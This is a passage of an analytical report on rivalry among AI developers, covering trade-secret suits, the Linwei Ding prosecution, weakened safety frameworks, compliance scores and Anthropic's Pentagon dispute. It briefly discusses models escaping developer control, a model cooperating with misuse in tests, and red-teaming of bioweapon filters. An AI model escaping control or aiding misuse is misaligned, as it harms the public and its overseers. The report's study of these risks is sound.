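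On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to refile. She found that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that if asking were enough to show theft, any employer who did so might be liable. She also found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. In July xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

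Lin held that xAI's allegations, even if true, did not show that OpenAI had broken the law. None of these rulings against xAI decided whether Li or anyone else stole from the company, and its separate suit against Li was still pending in June.

Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a further difficulty that even a stronger complaint would have faced. A company that steals a customer list reveals the theft when it starts calling the customers, but a stolen training method might only make a model somewhat better at mathematics, which the company's own research could also do. Tishler suggests that a plaintiff look for a sudden jump in ability, oddly similar features or a revealing patent application, but proof may require access to the rival's internal systems, which a plaintiff normally gets only after its case has survived a motion to dismiss. A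 company that used stolen research discreetly could therefore avoid liability, so developers still have good reason to distrust one another.

### Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018, five years before starting xAI. From February 2024 he filed, withdrew, refiled and amended several suits against OpenAI in his own name in California, according to OpenAI's (2025) answer in the xAI case. He accused OpenAI and Altman of "stealing a charity" by abandoning the original mission to enrich themselves, and his claim reached $150 billion.

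On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland ruled against Musk, finding that he had sued too late. The finding does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether anyone enriched himself improperly. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to AI Productivity's *Musk Files Ninth Circuit Appeal After OpenAI Case Dismissed on Technicality*.

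OpenAI called the trade-secret case part of Musk's "campaign of harassment". In July it asked Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million in legal expenses, arguing that xAI had sued to discourage its employees from joining a rival, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reported. To succeed, OpenAI must show bad faith, which requires much more than the two rulings it has won against xAI. A lawsuit can still frighten recruits whatever its merits. Li lost his job offer, and an engineer who read about him might hesitate before accepting a rival's offer.

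### What a court can inspect

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district, alleging that OpenAI had stolen hardware secrets to build consumer devices. Apple claims that OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, who had spent 24 years at Apple, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Apple also alleges that an engineer kept his Apple laptop after he left and used it to download confidential documents. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets.

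These allegations concern the conduct of OpenAI's own managers, which Lin had found missing from xAI's complaint. They are unproven, and Apple is not among the leading developers of AI models, but the case shows how much a court can reveal about a company's conduct. In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images (exact copies of the data) from the devices of 14 employees, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Later that month a judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple details of its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

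OpenAI responded by accusing a former employee of giving Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. It asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims.

Litigation is slow and expensive, but it can produce evidence that neither side would volunteer, and a judge can order a company to stop. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have no comparable way to check whether a rival has misused what they share. The companies have so far fought mainly by filing motions and appeals, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li after a court order. That is hard to reconcile with a state of nature, at least in hiring. But it is not evidence that the companies trust each other, because a judge imposed the restraint.

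### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

A theft for the benefit of Chinese companies was harder to deal with under American law. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. He also wanted to build his own start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

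The files, thousands of pages in all, described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. They included chip designs meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. A rival could not have learned any of this by distilling Google's models.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and added charges in February 2025. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government.

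Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case is evidence that an engineer stole from Google to help Chinese companies, but not that the Chinese government directed him.

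On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing. The prospect of arrest and a public trial may deter an engineer who is offered a fortune by a foreign company more than such a short sentence, which may have little effect.

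### When the other party is abroad

The court could punish Ding because he was in California, but the companies that might have used Google's files were in China, where an American judge can't order a search or enforce an injunction. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that civil suits and prosecutions are often inadequate in such cases.

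Congress tried to fill this gap with the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which authorises sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The Trump administration first used the act in February 2026. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), but it is unclear whether those sanctions relied on the same act. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* described the five entities as Ding's business network.

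Sanctions can cut a company off from American money and customers, but they can't retrieve a file or show whether anyone has used it. If OpenAI had recruited Ding, Google could have asked a judge to bar him from the job and order an examination of his devices, much as xAI and Apple did in their own disputes. Google can do little about a company in China that does no business in the United States, beyond asking the US government to act.

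The remaining defence is secrecy. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see its most sensitive algorithms and new products, partly because it feared foreign spying. Such rules also limit what employees can take to American rivals that might hire them. But they make it harder for staff to notice and object to a dangerous project, because fewer of them can see the work.

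## Safety commitments weakened by reference to competitors

For years, no law dealt specifically with whether AI developers kept their safety promises. The companies made these promises voluntarily, first to governments and then in safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. Between October 2024 and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added wording that lets a rival's conduct affect its own safety requirements.

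### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted 12 companies that had published a framework.

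### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if it was high or lower. Neither rule mentioned other companies.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, did mention competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so: OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

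OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. It also quoted a response to the new framework from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale AI risks. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

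OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause. Since it promised to announce any it made, this suggests that it has not used the exception, although outsiders have only that promise to rely on.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A footnote in the October 2024 version weakened that commitment. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

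Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, 8 July) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its promises about its own conduct differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a system be able to show that even the best-equipped states could not steal it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, better monitoring of its own development work, and published reports on the results. A company could keep all of these promises without being secure enough to meet the recommendation.

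Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The company kept some promises that depend on its competitors. These promises are about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

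| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
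| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this gives rivals no extra assurance because every company is free to do that.

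Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, submit it to outside reviewers. It also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them in public, though it describes them as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early.

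The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That overstates Anthropic's influence, since OpenAI had added its own exception ten months earlier, though Anthropic retreated from a clearer promise than any other laboratory had made.

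The remaining promises may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. The first promise in the table may never bind Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google are so close behind that it would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

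### Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add other checks to keep the model from becoming dangerous while unprotected. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, added that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In the accompanying post, Google DeepMind (2025) called it vital for all frontier developers to work together towards stronger security. The same day, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

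Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026) argues that safety is a global public good, and that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

Version 3.1 also makes comparisons with rivals part of the decision to release a model. If a Google DeepMind model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, the company may count the added risk of releasing its own as low. It may also judge the model's security against theft adequate if it matches that of comparable models, even where the framework recommends more.

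The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment to pause. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Frontier Risk review by a member of GovAI's staff, was more favourable. It praised stricter security against insiders and well-funded criminals, and new thresholds that trigger safeguards before a risk becomes severe. But it criticised the section on governance for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when Google DeepMind's teams disagree.

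### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem. If one company pauses to make its models safe while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that paused loses revenue and researchers, and therefore its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence on governments. The world may end up less safe than if that company had continued. This is Hobbes's argument about moderate people, except that Anthropic fears for the public as well as for itself.

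The argument is strongest for a long pause. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks to repair a filter and still be ahead when it resumes. But a promise to pause until safeguards are adequate has no time limit, and nobody knows how long it would take to secure a very capable model against a hostile state. Anthropic gave up the promise because it feared a situation that it concedes "has not yet arisen".

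How much a rival's carelessness should affect a developer's own safety commitments also depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Once one model with weak safeguards is public, a second adds little risk, because the attacker needs only one.

A model that escapes its developer's control is different, since each careless company adds a new chance of disaster. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%, and the fifth company adds nearly as much to that risk as the first. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lets the company consider the safeguards on rival models when it assesses misuse, but does not list them among the considerations for models that might act against their developers' wishes. For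 protection against theft, it allows the comparison for both misuse and loss of control.

A lone company's restraint might also change what its rivals do. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also announced a pause in the general release of Anthropic's new frontier models. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is only his account, but the spread of safety frameworks fits it. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. If he is right, a company that keeps a promise while others break theirs may benefit from doing so, which weakens the case for making the promise conditional.

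### Who decides that a rival has defected

Conditional promises can strengthen cooperation. Companies deal with one another repeatedly, as Askell and colleagues noted, so one that cheats can lose the benefit of everyone else's restraint. But this works only if the others can see who has cheated.

Under all three frameworks, the company that would benefit from an exception also decides whether it applies. OpenAI judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable with its own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the risk reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company must also approve. This extra approval is a real check, but everyone involved is part of Anthropic's own governance.

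The companies also differ in what they do when they are unsure about their rivals. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has behaved badly before it lowers its safeguards, so it keeps them in place if it can't tell. Anthropic must delay only when it has strong or clear evidence about its competitors, and without that evidence it has no duty to wait. Rivals that keep their safety work secret therefore free Anthropic from its commitment to delay, even if they have done nothing wrong.

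Honest mistakes alone could break up an agreement. Suppose four companies each keep to a standard as long as they believe the other three do, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival has cheated. That makes 12 judgements. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so almost half the time at least one company leaves by mistake. Its departure gives the others a real reason to leave. If one outside inspector judged each company once, with the same error rate, there would be four judgements and a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

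The standard can also fall without anyone breaking a rule. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI might be at 8 when a careless company releases a dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than its rival. Google DeepMind would then see two capable models with few safeguards and could judge that a third would add little risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow this decline, but each reduction adds little risk once the previous one has been made.

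Anthropic appears to recognise the problem. It writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Until that happens, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily.

### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far 16 companies had kept their 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

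The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, with OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%.

Companies did best where compliance cost them least. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

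A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well without describing how could still score zero. Other scores were too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. The study therefore measures what companies disclose better than what they do. The White House had created no way to check whether companies complied.

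The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, grades companies against an absolute standard rather than against their own promises. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators. They graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
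| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic ranked first, although the reviewers condemned its retreat. They found its framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside review. They also reported that Meta had backed away from its commitment to pause, bringing the total to four companies. xAI had thresholds for dangerous abilities but no procedure connecting them to release decisions. If xAI came close to automating AI research without such a procedure, Anthropic could not claim strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk, and its promise to match its competitors would lapse.

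The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, and the institute had to assume that company reports were truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add their own controls. These objections apply more to the low grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the frameworks.

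In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits to lapses in the first year. It finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers normally publish a system card, or safety report, with each new model. In 2025 several published theirs late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without one and published a short version about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

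OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. In Anthropic's tests that summer, GPT-4.1 was one of the models that cooperated most readily with misuse, so models below the frontier can need safety reports too.

xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. It published both documents in August. Z.ai and Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a framework two years later.

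A company gives up much less by publishing a safety report than by pausing development, and rivals can make little use of the report. Companies that publish these reports late give competitors reason to doubt that they will keep more demanding promises.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this voluntary system into law. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, so a delay like xAI's in publishing one for Grok 4 could now be illegal. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

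The law does not specify how strict a framework must be. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than the smallest company covered by the law earns in a day.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those duties, while its Preparedness Framework still describes voluntary practices that sometimes go further. This separation probably makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce. Google DeepMind appears to have kept a single framework.

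The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to restoring a duty to pause. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the most serious risks acceptable. The company makes that judgement first, but the EU's AI Office can overrule a company that points to its rivals as an excuse. The office can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

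Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The act still binds companies that refuse to sign, but they must show their compliance another way.

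## Refusing surveillance and autonomous weapons: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers also have use restrictions, which limit what customers may do with a model regardless of its abilities. In 2026 the strongest pressure to drop these restrictions came from the US Department of Defense, a customer of Anthropic that the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department told Anthropic to accept every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic lost military business as a result, while its rivals signed their own agreements.

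### How developers came to accept military work

Google and OpenAI once had much broader bans. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or injure people. By the end of that year OpenAI was working with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones.

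Google dropped its pledge in February 2025. In the post explaining the change, Hassabis and a colleague cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also cited competitors when they weakened their safety frameworks, though in dropping the pledge Google was thinking more of rival countries than rival companies.

Anthropic never banned military work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its policy for military customers allowed them to use its models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*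 (2026). The policy always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and relied on the Pentagon to honour the contract. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene when a user asks for something harmful. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor, which can't intervene and whose records Anthropic can't see. If an official had used Claude to compile a file on every resident of a city, Anthropic would probably not have known.

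### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

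Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, an objection that could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI had made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. An official reading these records by hand can follow only a few people, but a language model could summarise the movements of millions. A contract that allows every lawful use might therefore allow much of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

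From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were courteous, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. But Michael became suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post quoting the later appeal ruling at length. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to its use of Claude in the operation.

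Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Hegseth added that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

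Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

### The supply chain designation

A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

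In 2010, concern about attacks on military computer systems led Congress to create the first of the two designation powers that Hegseth used. The Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Applying this power to an American developer over a contract dispute was unprecedented, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) noted.

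The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. That morning, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

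Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The dispute also brought Anthropic goodwill, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. But Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused, and new app users would not obviously make up for billions of dollars in lost business.

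### OpenAI's agreement

The night before the deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's limits. The next evening, within hours of Trump's order, he announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified work. He said that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the contract included them (The Intercept, 2026). OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that the deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

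OpenAI published some of the contract's wording and, after criticism, amended it in early March.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, within the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | At first, compliance with existing law and no "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information; after the amendment, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
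| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare with current models | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other automated decisions | Not one of the two exceptions | No high-stakes decisions that law or policy reserves for a human |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters, and staff with security clearance |

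The companies differ most on weapons. Pentagon policy requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic's term would have barred the use of Claude in a weapon even if the policy allowed that weapon. OpenAI's contract mostly obliges the Pentagon to follow its own rules. OpenAI said that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by relaxing them later. It also said that the Pentagon would run the models only in the cloud and could not install them in a weapon.

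On surveillance, the first version relied largely on laws that let agencies buy personal data, which was the weakness Anthropic had complained about. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance was "misleading at best". Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment explicitly covered purchased data, and OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its models under the agreement without a further change to the contract. These changes brought OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position, but the word "intentional" still leaves room for agencies to collect Americans' messages while watching foreigners.

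OpenAI's stronger claim is about enforcement, because its filters and staff might notice a violation that Anthropic could never have seen. But a request to summarise one man's movements looks the same to a filter whether the official has a warrant for him or is working through a list of a million people. A system that counts requests might catch the second official, but only if it can recognise an authorised investigation. Amodei was referring to these protections when he wrote of "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff. The message leaked, and he later apologised for its tone.

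OpenAI tried to help its rival. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Neither request required OpenAI to give anything up. But by signing quickly, it gave the Pentagon another leading model just as the department was losing Claude, which reduced the pressure on Hegseth to compromise.

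### What xAI and Google agreed to

Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline. Axios reported that week that xAI would let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. xAI does not seem to have publicly asked for either of Anthropic's exceptions.

Google's Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil for unclassified work since the platform's launch in December 2025. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had also agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. These terms are weaker than those in OpenAI's amended agreement, since a statement of intended use might not bind the customer.

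In May the Pentagon announced agreements covering its classified networks with a wider group of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

Suppliers can impose a limit like Anthropic's only if every capable one insists on it. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Once xAI had agreed, that chance was zero. Hegseth could then threaten Anthropic knowing he would still have a model to use, though it might not have been as good as Claude, whose "exquisite capabilities" he had praised to Amodei in person.

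### Support from rivals' employees and from Microsoft

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking both companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. In Askell and colleagues' model, the employees were trying to raise *p*, each company's estimate of the chance that its rivals would cooperate. By 2 March the letter had almost 900 signatures, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to CNBC.

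Their support was conspicuous but not necessarily typical. Google's parent company has more than 180,000 employees, so fewer than one in 200 had signed, and some signed anonymously. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, went further and resigned in March over the agreement, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received.

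Some employees also supported Anthropic in court. In San Francisco, 38 people who worked on AI at major companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief arguing that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities in the federal appeals court in Washington.

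In April that court received 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians and four technology trade associations. The associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not file briefs in Washington as companies.

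Microsoft did support Anthropic in its own name, in a brief to the San Francisco court in March. It said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to start a war without human control. Microsoft develops its own models, but it had strong commercial reasons to take Anthropic's side. It had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it would have had to find and remove any Claude models in the products it sold to the Pentagon.

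### The courts disagree

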